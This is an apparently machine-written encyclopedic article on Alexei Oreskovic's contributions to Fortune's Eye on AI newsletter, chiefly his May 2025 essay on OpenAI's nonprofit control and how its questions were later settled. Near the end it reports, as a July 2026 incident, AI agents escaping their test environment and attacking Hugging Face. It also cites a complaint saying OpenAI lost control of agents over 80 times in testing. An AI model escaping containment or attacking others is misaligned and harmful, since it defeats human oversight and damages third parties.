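# Alexei Oreskovic's contributions to Fortune's Eye on AI newsletter

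## The newsletter and Oreskovic's place in it

Eye on AI is an email newsletter on artificial intelligence and business from Fortune, the American business magazine. Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, is its lead author, and a small, changing group of colleagues also writes for it. Alexei Oreskovic, the magazine's tech editor, contributes occasionally. His byline is on at least six issues between August 2022 and May 2025, one of them shared with Kahn. The latest of the six, from 6 May 2025, is about the decision by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to leave a nonprofit in control of its business.

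### Subject, readers and rhythm

According to its archive page, Fortune's *Eye on AI* covers the companies building AI, how the Fortune 500 (the magazine's ranking of the largest American companies) are handling it, and its effects on the economy and society. The newsletter seems to be meant for people who run companies, invest in them or advise them. Issues in autumn 2026 covered Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, a coming shakeout among firms that rent out AI computing power, and why big companies struggle to get value from AI. The newsletter also regularly covers policy. Kahn devoted the 13 October 2026 issue to strict liability, the idea that AI companies should pay for harm their products cause even if nobody can prove carelessness.

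The newsletter was weekly in February 2021, according to the web version of that month's issue by Kahn (2021), *Can A.I. bring back the three-martini lunch?* In the winter of 2022–23 it usually came out on Tuesdays, with an occasional extra issue later in the week, according to the list on Fortune's *Brainstorm A.I* page. Extra issues were still considered special on 22 December 2023, when Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, welcomed readers to "December's special edition". By 8 February 2024 the newsletter came out every Tuesday and Thursday, so the change probably happened around the turn of the year. It still came out on those days in November 2026, and by then it shared its web page with a weekly video show, Fortune AI Weekly.

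The newsletter has close ties to Brainstorm AI, the conference series that Fortune runs for executives, investors and AI researchers. Kahn leads both, according to Masters of Scale's *AI Roundup*, a podcast page that introduces him as a guest. The consulting firm Accenture has sponsored both. In *Everything we learned at Brainstorm AI this year*, Oreskovic (2023) quoted Accenture's chief technology officer on retraining workers and disclosed in the same sentence that the firm sponsored Eye on AI. The disclosure is proper, but the arrangement matters for judging Oreskovic's record because two of his six issues report on a conference that Fortune itself hosts.

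### The parts of an issue

The issue of 11 October 2022, *Is it too early to worry about killer robots?* (Oreskovic, 2022), is a good example of the format. After a brief greeting, it opened with the lead essay, the signed piece that makes an issue's main argument. Oreskovic's essay was about six robot makers that had pledged not to arm their machines. Below his signature was an invitation to the next Brainstorm conference, for anyone wanting to use AI to "supercharge your business". Short news items followed, about a charity that used satellite images to direct hurricane aid and a new chip in Google's phones. The research section covered one result, DeepMind's AlphaTensor, an AI system that had found a faster way to multiply matrices. The issue ended with links to Fortune's own articles and a longer item called "Brainfood", about a program that generates music.

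The newsletter's sections vary from week to week. The issue of 23 August 2022 had a section on appointments. In December 2022, a page of quotations from conference speakers replaced the news items, and the special edition of December 2023 had only the lead essay and links. Any upcoming events these issues listed were Fortune's own conferences. In later years, a short summary of contents appeared at the top, as in Goldman and Meyer (2024), *Fortune Brainstorm AI showed cautious optimism, but companies are growing skeptical*, and Kahn (2025), *Highlights from Fortune Brainstorm AI San Francisco*.

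The lead essay presents the writer's own views, while the short items below it mostly relay other outlets' reporting. In the issue of 10 January 2023, *The A.I. lawyer's courtroom debut is a stunt*, Oreskovic (2023) gives his view of AI in the courts only in the lead essay. In the short items, he takes the terms of Microsoft's planned investment in OpenAI from the news site Semafor and the details of a legal settlement by Meta from the Wall Street Journal.

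*Capitol Records' new A.I. artist* (Kahn and Oreskovic, 2022), the August 2022 issue, divides the work between its authors in the same way. Although the byline is joint, Oreskovic signed the lead essay, and a line under his signature credits Kahn with the rest of the edition. Kahn therefore wrote the long closing item on whether it is ethical to use AI-generated images.

### Who writes it

Kahn has been the newsletter's one constant writer. In its note on him, Fortune accurately says that he "co-authors" it, since someone else has usually written the second weekly issue. In early 2024 that was Sage Lazzaro, a contributing writer. Of the fifteen issues that Fortune lists from 8 February to 28 March 2024, Lazzaro wrote eight, Kahn wrote six, and Verne Kopytoff stood in for one.

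Sharon Goldman, who had joined Fortune in March 2024, took over most Thursday issues from Lazzaro in April 2025. Of the fifteen issues Fortune lists from 15 April to 3 June 2025, Goldman wrote eight, Kahn six and Oreskovic one. Beatrice Nolan's byline appears in September 2025. The team had changed again by autumn 2026. From 6 October to 24 November, Kahn wrote seven issues, Nolan five and Emily Forlini three, while Goldman wrote none.

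Oreskovic has never been part of this rotation. Fortune sent out 87 issues from 20 February to 23 December 2025, the year of his best-documented issue in the newsletter's archive. He wrote one of the 87, and Kahn, Goldman, Lazzaro and Nolan wrote the rest.

Oreskovic's main job is outside the newsletter. According to the biography on Fortune's *Alexei Oreskovic* page, he is based in San Francisco and has reported on the technology industry for more than two decades, from the dotcom boom and bust through smartphones to social networks. At Reuters he was a tech correspondent and led the coverage of Google, Facebook and Twitter. He was then global tech editor and West Coast bureau chief at Business Insider, and features editor for the tech section of Insider. The earliest article in Fortune's archive of his work, dated 9 August 2022, is a test drive of an electric car. He introduced himself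 to Eye on AI's readers as deputy tech editor that October and as tech editor in December.

Oreskovic has spent his career reporting on companies and continues to do so. In April and May 2026 he covered Apple's change of chief executive, quarterly results at Intel and Google, and the prospectus for SpaceX's share sale. Much of this coverage involves AI, usually as something a large company is selling or spending money on.

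### The issues under his name

| Date | Title | Subject of the lead essay | Byline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 August 2022 | Capitol Records' new A.I. artist could signal the future of the music business | A record label signs a virtual rapper | Kahn and Oreskovic |
| 11 October 2022 | Is it too early to worry about killer robots? | Robot makers' pledge against weapons | Oreskovic |
| 7 December 2022 | A.I. luminaries expressed awe, and caution, at the technology's breakthrough moment | Fortune's conference, days after ChatGPT's release | Oreskovic |
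| 10 January 2023 | The A.I. lawyer's courtroom debut is a stunt ... | AI as lawyer, juror and judge | Oreskovic |
| 15 December 2023 | Everything we learned at Brainstorm AI this year | Fortune's conference a year later | Oreskovic |
| 6 May 2025 | OpenAI's retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions | Who controls OpenAI | Oreskovic |

Four of the six issues appeared within five months, from August 2022 to January 2023. The fifth came eleven months later, and the sixth, on OpenAI, almost seventeen months after that.

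Oreskovic mostly wrote as a substitute. He told readers he was "filling in for Jeremy" in October 2022 and January 2023, and *A.I. luminaries expressed awe, and caution, at the technology's breakthrough moment* (Oreskovic, 2022) opened the same way in December. The issue of 6 May 2025 went out on a Tuesday, Kahn's usual day. Kahn was back the following Tuesday with takeaways from Fortune's London conference, so the conference may well be why he needed cover. Because the timing of these issues depended on Kahn's absences, it is weak evidence of what Oreskovic most wanted to say about AI, though he presumably had some freedom to choose his subject.

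Six is a minimum. The count covers these periods:

- Oreskovic's own articles from 9 August 2022 to 3 March 2023, as Fortune lists them, from 10 July 2023 to 3 January 2024, on a Fortune list of the same kind, and from 30 March to 15 June 2026.
- The newsletter's issues from 8 February to 28 March 2024, from autumn 2024 to 22 January 2025, from 20 February 2025 to Fortune's issue of 29 January 2026, from 19 February to 9 April 2026, from 19 May to 2 July 2026, and from 6 October to 24 November 2026.

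An issue outside those dates would add to the total. A few columns within them might too, because Fortune's lists don't show which newsletter they belonged to. The two most likely candidates both went out on a Tuesday. One, on the troubles of self-driving cars, ran on 18 October 2022, a week after Oreskovic had filled in for Kahn. The other, on a Spanish startup that makes video with AI, ran on 28 April 2026. Even if both were issues of Eye on AI, he would still be an occasional contributor.

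### Why the count is easy to inflate

Fortune publishes several newsletters. Term Sheet, by Allie Garfinkle, covers startups and venture capital. Fortune Tech, usually by Andrew Nusca, covers the whole technology industry. CEO Daily, CFO Daily and CIO Intelligence are for people in those jobs, and MPW Daily is about women in business. Eye on AI is the only one of these about a single technology, but the others also cover AI constantly because their readers care about it.

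Fortune's article lists put most of this output under the heading "Newsletters" without naming the newsletter. The article's own page gives the name. Counting the AI pieces under that heading in Oreskovic's archive will overstate the number of Eye on AI issues. Of his eleven earliest pieces for Fortune, nine have the heading, but only four of the nine are certainly issues of Eye on AI. Others cover WeWork founder Adam Neumann and Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse.

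Some of Oreskovic's newsletter columns from 2026 are even easier to mistake for issues of Eye on AI. Oreskovic wrote one every weekday from 30 March to 3 April, including one about Microsoft's use of Anthropic's technology and another about OpenAI's purchase of a tech talk show. But Fortune lists only two issues of Eye on AI for that week, by Kahn on Tuesday and Goldman on Thursday. On 10 March, Fortune also ran a newsletter column by Oreskovic on Anthropic's court fight with the Trump administration, but that day's Eye on AI was Kahn's, about a study of AI and jobs. Where the newsletter's name is visible, it also indicates a different newsletter. Oreskovic's column of 26 March, on Meta's defeats in court, belonged to Fortune Tech.

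Some genuine issues also appear under other headings. Of the fifteen issues of Eye on AI that Fortune lists from 9 September to 28 October 2025, only five are under "Newsletters", while nine are under "AI" and one is under "Big Tech". An article can be reliably identified as an issue if its own page carries the name Eye on AI or if it appears in the newsletter's own archive. Five of Oreskovic's six issues carry the name, and the issue of 6 May 2025 appears in the archive.

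### Terms for the OpenAI story

Following that issue requires some knowledge of OpenAI's structure. OpenAI, like Anthropic and Google DeepMind, is a frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable AI models. The OpenAI nonprofit is the charitable parent that controls the business, and its mission is to ensure that AI benefits all of humanity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

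A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI first planned its restructuring, a change of corporate form, to end the nonprofit's control. That was still the plan on 17 April 2025, when Goldman wrote in Eye on AI about the advisers OpenAI had recruited for its nonprofit. Less than three weeks later OpenAI revised the plan, and Oreskovic wrote the next day's issue.

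## The May 2025 issue on who controls OpenAI

On the evening of 5 May 2025, Oreskovic published an article about OpenAI's reversal, and the next day he used almost the same text as the lead essay of Eye on AI. In *OpenAI’s retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions*, Oreskovic (2025) argued that OpenAI had hidden the conflict between its mission and its profits without resolving it. He made the case mostly by asking how the new arrangement would work, though several of his questions already had at least partial answers when the issue went out.

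### The dispute up to 5 May

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed, so they set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, according to ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's business school. Anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit, whose directors had to put its mission first even if investors never made any money.

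In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, but took him back within days under pressure from investors and from employees who threatened to quit. Altman had been considering a new structure since then, partly to reassure investors, according to Axios' *OpenAI scuttles for-profit transformation* (2025). In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control" the business (*Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, 2024). The nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. OpenAI said it proposed the change because it needed far more capital than it had expected and investors wanted ordinary shares.

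Several groups and competitors opposed the conversion. Elon Musk, a cofounder who now ran a rival, xAI, had sued in 2024. In March 2025 a judge refused to block the conversion immediately but offered a quick trial, as Fortune (2025) reported. Meta, another competitor, urged California's attorney general to stop the plan, according to The News International. A group of nonprofits and labor organizations petitioned the same official in April. Later that month Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues (2025) appealed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter from legal scholars, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees. They argued that the nonprofit's directors owed the public a duty that the two officials could enforce. Directors of an independent public benefit corporation would have no such duty, and only shareholders could sue them over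 how they balanced profit and purpose.

Eye on AI had already covered much of this. In *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*, Goldman (2025) wrote the lead essay of 17 April about a commission that OpenAI had just appointed to advise on its philanthropy. She suspected that the appointments had as much to do with winning over California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose approval OpenAI needed, as with philanthropy. She also thought the commission marked the end of the nonprofit's old role, since its task seemed to be helping other charities use AI. She assumed that OpenAI would probably get its way by the end of the year, which was a reasonable guess but was soon out of date.

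OpenAI announced in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (2025) that the nonprofit would keep control and become a large shareholder. The subsidiary would still become a public benefit corporation, and ordinary stock would replace the capped returns. OpenAI had therefore dropped only one part of the December plan, though it was the part its critics cared about most.

### The argument of the essay

Oreskovic began with the surprising news that Altman and OpenAI had "backed down". He wrote that the company wanted to get its critics, the "monkeys", off its back, but may only have exchanged them for gremlins. He wrote only "Sure" in response to Altman apparently telling reporters that Musk's lawsuit had nothing to do with the decision.

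The suspicion behind the joke is reasonable, but Oreskovic had no evidence for it. His use of "apparently" suggests he was relying on other people's accounts of the call. In the answer Axios printed, Altman told reporters they were "obsessed with Elon" and that OpenAI's job was to think about its mission, which is more of a dodge than a denial. The attorneys general alone could account for the retreat, but Musk's suit and the April petition made similar complaints, so their effects are hard to separate.

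Oreskovic argued that the nonprofit's mission to make AI benefit everyone conflicts with ChatGPT's purpose of making money. He wrote that this conflict led to the plan for a clean break, and that putting the new corporation under the nonprofit leaves the problem "to fester until the next crisis".

Oreskovic's account of the motive is partly his own inference, because OpenAI had talked about raising capital. The two explanations are reasonably compatible, since a nonprofit that may put its mission ahead of returns is a risk for investors. The conclusion is sound but modest. Any company with a charitable mission and outside investors has this conflict, whatever its legal form. Its structure can determine who decides when the mission and investors' interests conflict, and most of Oreskovic's questions are about that.

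The essay's one serious gap is that Oreskovic never mentioned the end of the profit cap, the part of OpenAI's old structure that dealt most directly with his subject. *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025) did mention it, and Fortune had published that Associated Press report on its site on Monday afternoon.

### Who would run the company

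Oreskovic asked whether the nonprofit could exercise "any meaningful control" over the new corporation's daily activities. A parent organization usually controls a company by choosing its directors, who in turn appoint the chief executive to run the business. On Monday's call with reporters, Bret Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's board, said that the nonprofit would pick the corporation's directors. O'Brien and Beaty reported that these would probably be the nonprofit's own board members at first. Oreskovic left this out, although it was the best available answer to his question.

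OpenAI's lawyers gave more detail ten days later in a letter to Bonta. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), the nonprofit alone would appoint the directors and could remove them at any time for any reason. It would also need to consent to a sale or a change of mission. Delaware law would require the directors to consider the mission, the shareholders and the people the company affects.

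These are strong powers, but the nonprofit has to be willing to use them. The board fired Altman in 2023 but could not keep him out. According to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), he had much tighter control of the nonprofit's board by May 2025, so another firing was possible mainly in theory. Having the same people on both boards also makes it less likely that one will challenge the other. The details Oreskovic left out therefore don't remove his doubt.

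His question about the philanthropic advisers was easier to answer. He wondered whether they would have a veto over OpenAI's plans or be more like Meta's "infamously impotent" oversight board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI (2025) had said in *OpenAI announces nonprofit commission advisors* that they would gather views from communities and submit findings to OpenAI's board within 90 days. The announcement gave them no veto, and their subject was philanthropy rather than products or safety. Goldman's issue had already made most of this clear.

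### How new investors could weaken the nonprofit

Altman had said that building AGI might eventually cost trillions of dollars. Oreskovic reasoned that investors who supplied the money would want shares, and asked whether issuing them could dilute the nonprofit's stake and its control. He also asked whether the nonprofit had supervoting shares, which carry more than one vote each.

Dilution happens because a company usually raises money by creating new shares. Existing owners keep their shares, but those shares become a smaller part of the total. Suppose the corporation has 100 shares, of which the nonprofit owns 55 (an invented split), and investors value the company at $260 billion, or $2.6 billion per share. A new investor who puts in $40 billion receives about 15.4 new shares, bringing the total to 115.4. In the last row, the company later doubles its number of shares to raise more money.

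| Stage (illustration only) | Nonprofit's part of all shares, and of votes at one vote per share | Nonprofit's part of votes if its shares carry ten votes each |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 55% | 92% |
| After the $40 billion investment | 48% | 90% |
| After the number of shares doubles | 24% | 76% |

With ordinary shares, the nonprofit loses its voting majority in a single funding round. Supervoting shares with ten votes each let it keep that majority until it owns less than about 9% of the company, but its portion of the profits shrinks just as fast as with ordinary shares.

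OpenAI's nonprofit might not have held a majority in the first place. On Monday, Taylor declined to give the size of its stake. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on nonprofits at the University of California, Los Angeles, told ProMarket that she expected it to be large but below half. She concluded that the nonprofit would need outsize voting rights on decisions about AI development. Oreskovic had identified the right weakness, but votes are not the only way to protect control. Another is a right to appoint directors regardless of the number of shares held, and the lawyers' letter to Bonta seems to describe something like this.

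### SoftBank, Microsoft and the money

The largest investment at risk was a $40 billion deal with the Japanese company SoftBank. Oreskovic reported that Altman considered it on track, even though it had at first required OpenAI to become a "fully for-profit corporation". SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) set out a narrower condition. The first payment would be $10 billion in April and the second up to $30 billion in December, but the second would fall to $10 billion unless OpenAI changed its "economic waterfall", the order in which investors, employees and the nonprofit receive the profits. The deadline for that change was the end of 2025, or in some circumstances early 2026.

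SoftBank's published condition concerned who gets the money and did not mention who controls the company. OpenAI could keep the nonprofit in charge, replace the capped returns with stock, and still hope to collect the full amount. That makes Altman's confidence less puzzling than it seems in the essay.

Oreskovic added that OpenAI needed many more investors, who might not be "so accommodating". Altman said on the call that the new structure was good enough for raising money, and that he was happy to do without investors who did not care about the mission. The letter to Bonta partly supports Oreskovic. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the existing structure. However, they blamed its unfamiliar form of ownership, which the move to ordinary stock would change.

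The essay mentions Microsoft in one sentence, citing Bloomberg's report that OpenAI's largest investor was still negotiating. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion and wanted to be sure that any change protected that investment, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Microsoft Is Key Holdout for OpenAI Restructuring Plan* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's story. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Backtracks, Says Nonprofit Will Retain Control* (2025) reports that Microsoft was also negotiating its share of OpenAI's revenue.

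These talks were difficult because Microsoft held rights to capped profits, and the companies had to agree on how much ordinary stock those rights were worth. Both had hired investment banks to work on this the previous autumn (Fortune, 2024). Oreskovic treated Microsoft as a separate obstacle, but a bigger stake for Microsoft would leave less for everyone else, so the talks were also partly about how large a shareholder the nonprofit would be. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, with the nonprofit still in control, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025).

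### What Musk would do next

The essay ends with Musk, who had offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI earlier in the year. Oreskovic asks whether Musk will drop his lawsuit or bid again, "assuming the bid was ever serious."

Before the issue went out, Reuters had already answered the question of whether Musk would continue his lawsuit against OpenAI. On Monday evening, Hu (2025) reported in *Elon Musk to keep lawsuit against OpenAI despite nonprofit control statement* that he would, according to his lawyer, Marc Toberoff. Musk did continue the lawsuit, and a jury rejected his claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late (Fortune, 2026).

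It is harder to say whether the bid was serious. According to Hairsine, Taylor testified at the trial that OpenAI received a formal offer, but OpenAI's lawyers had called it a sham in their letter to Bonta. The bid could matter even if Musk never expected to win, because it put a public price on the nonprofit's control. The lawyers complained that the April petitioners wanted a valuation based on the bid, and argued that it was irrelevant once the nonprofit was keeping control. Oreskovic didn't consider that, on that view, the retreat weakened the case for a second bid.

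### The case that Altman and Taylor made

OpenAI's leaders rejected the premise of the essay. In his statement, Taylor said the nonprofit had always controlled the business, would continue to, and would share its mission with the new corporation. Altman went further in his letter to employees, writing that people were using ChatGPT for health problems, science and learning, and that providing it was one of the most direct ways of fulfilling the mission. He said people wanted more AI than OpenAI could supply, and that meeting the demand might take trillions of dollars. For Altman, then, selling the product and serving humanity were largely the same activity. The nonprofit would also have more to spend as the business grew.

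This is a real objection to Oreskovic, who assumed the conflict exists. A popular and useful product can serve both aims most of the time. But Altman's argument is weaker when pursuing the mission would cost money, for instance if OpenAI had to delay a profitable model because it might be dangerous. Hedley and colleagues pointed to a harder case in OpenAI's charter, which commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first, and to help that rival instead. A nonprofit whose wealth depends on OpenAI's share price would have a financial reason to hesitate over doing this, so Altman's last point partly supports Oreskovic's view.

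Oreskovic was too dismissive in one respect when he wrote that the new approach "simply" hides the problem, because the nonprofit kept the legal power to overrule the business, which it would have lost under the December plan. Reuters wrote in *OpenAI Dials Back Conversion Plan, Nonprofit to Retain Control* that the change would likely limit Altman's power.

### From Monday's article to Tuesday's newsletter

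The essay differs little from *OpenAI's big reversal on its planned restructuring may replace one problem* (Oreskovic, 2025), his article from Monday evening. For the newsletter, Oreskovic added the sentence on Microsoft and a quotation from Toberoff. He also changed "Monday evening" to "Tuesday morning" in his closing remark that Musk had posted nothing about the news on X. The thesis, the jokes and the other questions are the same.

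The essay is therefore quick news analysis, which explains why Oreskovic asks more questions than he answers. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known all the terms that night, and many were still under negotiation. But he had until Tuesday afternoon to revise the essay, and by then he could have added Taylor's remarks about the board and Musk's decision to continue.

Both versions state that Musk "invested $100 million" in OpenAI's early days. The number probably comes from Musk, who tweeted in March 2023 that he had donated about that much, as Fortune (2023) reported. In a December 2024 post, OpenAI put all cash donations at $137 million, with less than a third from Musk, or under $46 million. Fortune itself had put his contribution at around $45 million in March 2025. Musk later testified that he had contributed $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on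 Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). "Invested" is also misleading because Musk gave the money to a charity and received no shares, and his lawsuit depended on what OpenAI owed him as a donor.

The other slip is only in the newsletter, where Oreskovic quoted Toberoff as calling OpenAI's move a "transparent doge". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Says OpenAI Reform Proposal ‘Changes Nothing’* (2025) gives the actual phrase, "transparent dodge", so this is almost certainly a typo. More importantly, Oreskovic wrote that the move failed to resolve "the core issue" but did not say what Toberoff thought the issue was. Toberoff's complaint, which leaving the nonprofit in control could not settle, was that charitable assets had gone, and would still go, to private people and companies, including Altman and Microsoft.

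### The short news items

Below the essay, Oreskovic ran three brief items, two of them about children. The first said that Google planned to open its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 that week, according to the New York Times. Oreskovic reported that Google promised safeguards against unsafe content and that child protection groups were worried, and he took no side. The second was about a letter from more than 250 chief executives, including those of Microsoft and Uber, calling for schools to require computer science and AI. He headed it "AI high school curriculum", though the letter covered every grade from kindergarten up. The third was about Anthropic, which was offering researchers in biology and the life sciences up to $20,000 in credits to use its models.

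The issue linked to other Fortune coverage, including his own story on Meta's rising spending on AI infrastructure. Two other linked stories were about risks to users. Goldman wrote about why ChatGPT had become too eager to please, and Beth Greenfield covered experts' warnings about teenagers and AI companions.

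## How the issue's questions about OpenAI were answered

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, almost six months after Oreskovic's issue, and the terms settled several of his questions. New investors can't dilute away the nonprofit's power to appoint directors, and both SoftBank and Microsoft accepted nonprofit control of the company. His main doubt was whether the nonprofit would restrain the business in practice. That question is still open in late 2026, and events that year have mostly strengthened his doubt.

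### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of Delaware and California both attached conditions before agreeing not to object. State law makes Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Her office hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser to examine the deal. The California Department of Justice (2025) set out similar conditions in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI:

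- The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them, as OpenAI's lawyers had told California in May.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The nonprofit must give California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of mission.

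In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Hedley, Calvin and two other critics of the original plan compared the result with what came before. The table summarizes part of their comparison.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 proposal | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What the nonprofit controls | Management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Safety and security decisions, and the choice of directors |
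| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough |

The critics called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's mission. The nonprofit ended up with less authority than it had before the dispute, which Oreskovic did not predict in his essay.

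### Control over the daily business

Oreskovic asked about day-to-day control, which the nonprofit mostly lacks outside safety and security. It chooses the directors and approves a few large changes, but it has no direct say over prices, products or lobbying unless they raise a safety issue.

The nonprofit's power over directors is also weaker than it looks, because the two boards are nearly the same. When the restructuring closed, seven of the nonprofit's eight directors also sat on the corporation's board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI said it overlapped the boards to avoid "fragmented governance". But as Not For Private Gain pointed out, the power to fire directors means little if the people holding it are loyal mainly to the corporation.

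The overlap between the two boards had hardly shrunk a year later. Only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors were not on the corporation's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the deal. The second, AI safety specialist Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, several weeks before the deadline for adding such a director. The review called this the bare minimum. That is a fair description of the number of such directors, but Christiano does have the relevant expertise that earlier critics had urged OpenAI to seek.

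Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Altman's firing in 2023 is an obvious counterexample, although his return within days rather supports Weissman's view. Tyler Whitmer, one of the four who wrote the Not For Private Gain statement, was more hopeful in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. He thought the arrangement could go well but that a lot depended on the boards.

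### Who has a veto

The philanthropic advisers never got a veto, but they had some influence over the nonprofit's giving. Taylor wrote in October 2025 that the nonprofit's plans built on their recommendations, and announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to reducing AI's risks.

The Safety and Security Committee has the veto Oreskovic was looking for. Under the memorandum, it has "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. Kolter may attend every meeting of the corporation's board and receives the same information as its directors. On paper, the committee's power is far broader than that of Meta's oversight board, which Oreskovic used as a comparison.

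How well the committee works is less clear. A board resolution from September 2024 defines its authority, but OpenAI had not published the resolution when Not For Private Gain assessed the deal. The critics also doubted that part-time directors could supervise a company with thousands of employees unless they had full-time staff of their own. *OpenAI Report Card* treats proper staffing of the committee as one of California's requirements, but the memorandum does not include it. The memorandum only entitles the nonprofit to reasonable help from the corporation, so the committee has to rely on the company it supervises.

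The hardest test so far came in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. Bonta sued in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit and the corporation as defendants. It blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and it states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. When he let the restructuring go ahead, Bonta had stressed concessions that would make OpenAI prioritize safety, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

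OpenAI disputes his account. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident.

Oreskovic predicted that the conflict between mission and profit would fester until the next crisis. This may be that crisis, though Bonta's claim that commercial haste caused the failures is still only an allegation. The committee has authority over the development of models as well as their release, but the attack shows that a veto over releases is little help when the harm comes from models still in testing. The lawsuit may not settle whether the nonprofit's control works, because Bonta brought it under unfair competition and public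 nuisance laws.

### Dilution

OpenAI solved the problem of dilution by giving the nonprofit "Class N" stock, which carries the power to appoint directors regardless of how many ordinary shares the nonprofit owns. The corporation needs the nonprofit's written approval to issue more Class N stock. It also needs approval to issue most other shares with a vote on directors, except for one class of stock meant mainly for acquisitions. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, two advocates from a coalition that had opposed the original plan, noted in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that the nonprofit could sell its whole 26% stake and still choose the board.

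This mostly addresses Oreskovic's worry about long-term control, but it leaves two gaps. The nonprofit's board can give up the Class N stock. According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote.

The second gap is narrow for now. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft held about 27% of the corporation, and employees and other investors held 47%. If each share carries one vote, shareholders other than the nonprofit had 74% of the votes, and they would have needed about nine-tenths of those to reach the two-thirds required to remove a director the nonprofit supported. Without Microsoft, the others could have reached two-thirds only if the nonprofit joined them. Shareholders can therefore remove directors for putting the mission first, but the nonprofit would choose the replacements.

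Oreskovic's concern about the nonprofit's financial stake was sound. Microsoft would have held 32.5% of OpenAI without the recent funding rounds, according to Microsoft (2025), so those rounds cut its stake by about a sixth. Future rounds will also reduce the nonprofit's stake.

The nonprofit has one protection, a warrant that gives it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The October figures imply that the whole company is worth about $500 billion, so if the number of shares stayed the same, its value would have to exceed $5 trillion for the nonprofit to receive them. OpenAI argues that the stake and warrant together position the nonprofit to gain more than any other single owner in the long run. Critics reply that OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the nonprofit could receive under the warrant. They also worry that the warrant gives the nonprofit a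 reason to favor speed over caution.

By December 2026, OpenAI's nonprofit was the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

### The investors

Investors accepted the nonprofit, although Oreskovic had suggested they might refuse. A few days before OpenAI completed its restructuring, SoftBank reportedly approved $22.5 billion of the funding it had announced in March, on condition that the restructuring go through (SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025)). By September 2026 investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI in total, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. Altman was right that the new structure was good enough for raising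 money. Ending the profit caps probably helped a lot.

Microsoft negotiated tougher terms. Its stake was worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times what it had invested. It kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any models that count as AGI. An independent panel must now verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

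In that day's issue of Eye on AI, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Fortune, 2025), Beatrice Nolan wrote that Microsoft appeared to have won significant concessions. She explained that previously OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Nolan thus answered the question Oreskovic had left open when he noted that Microsoft was still negotiating.

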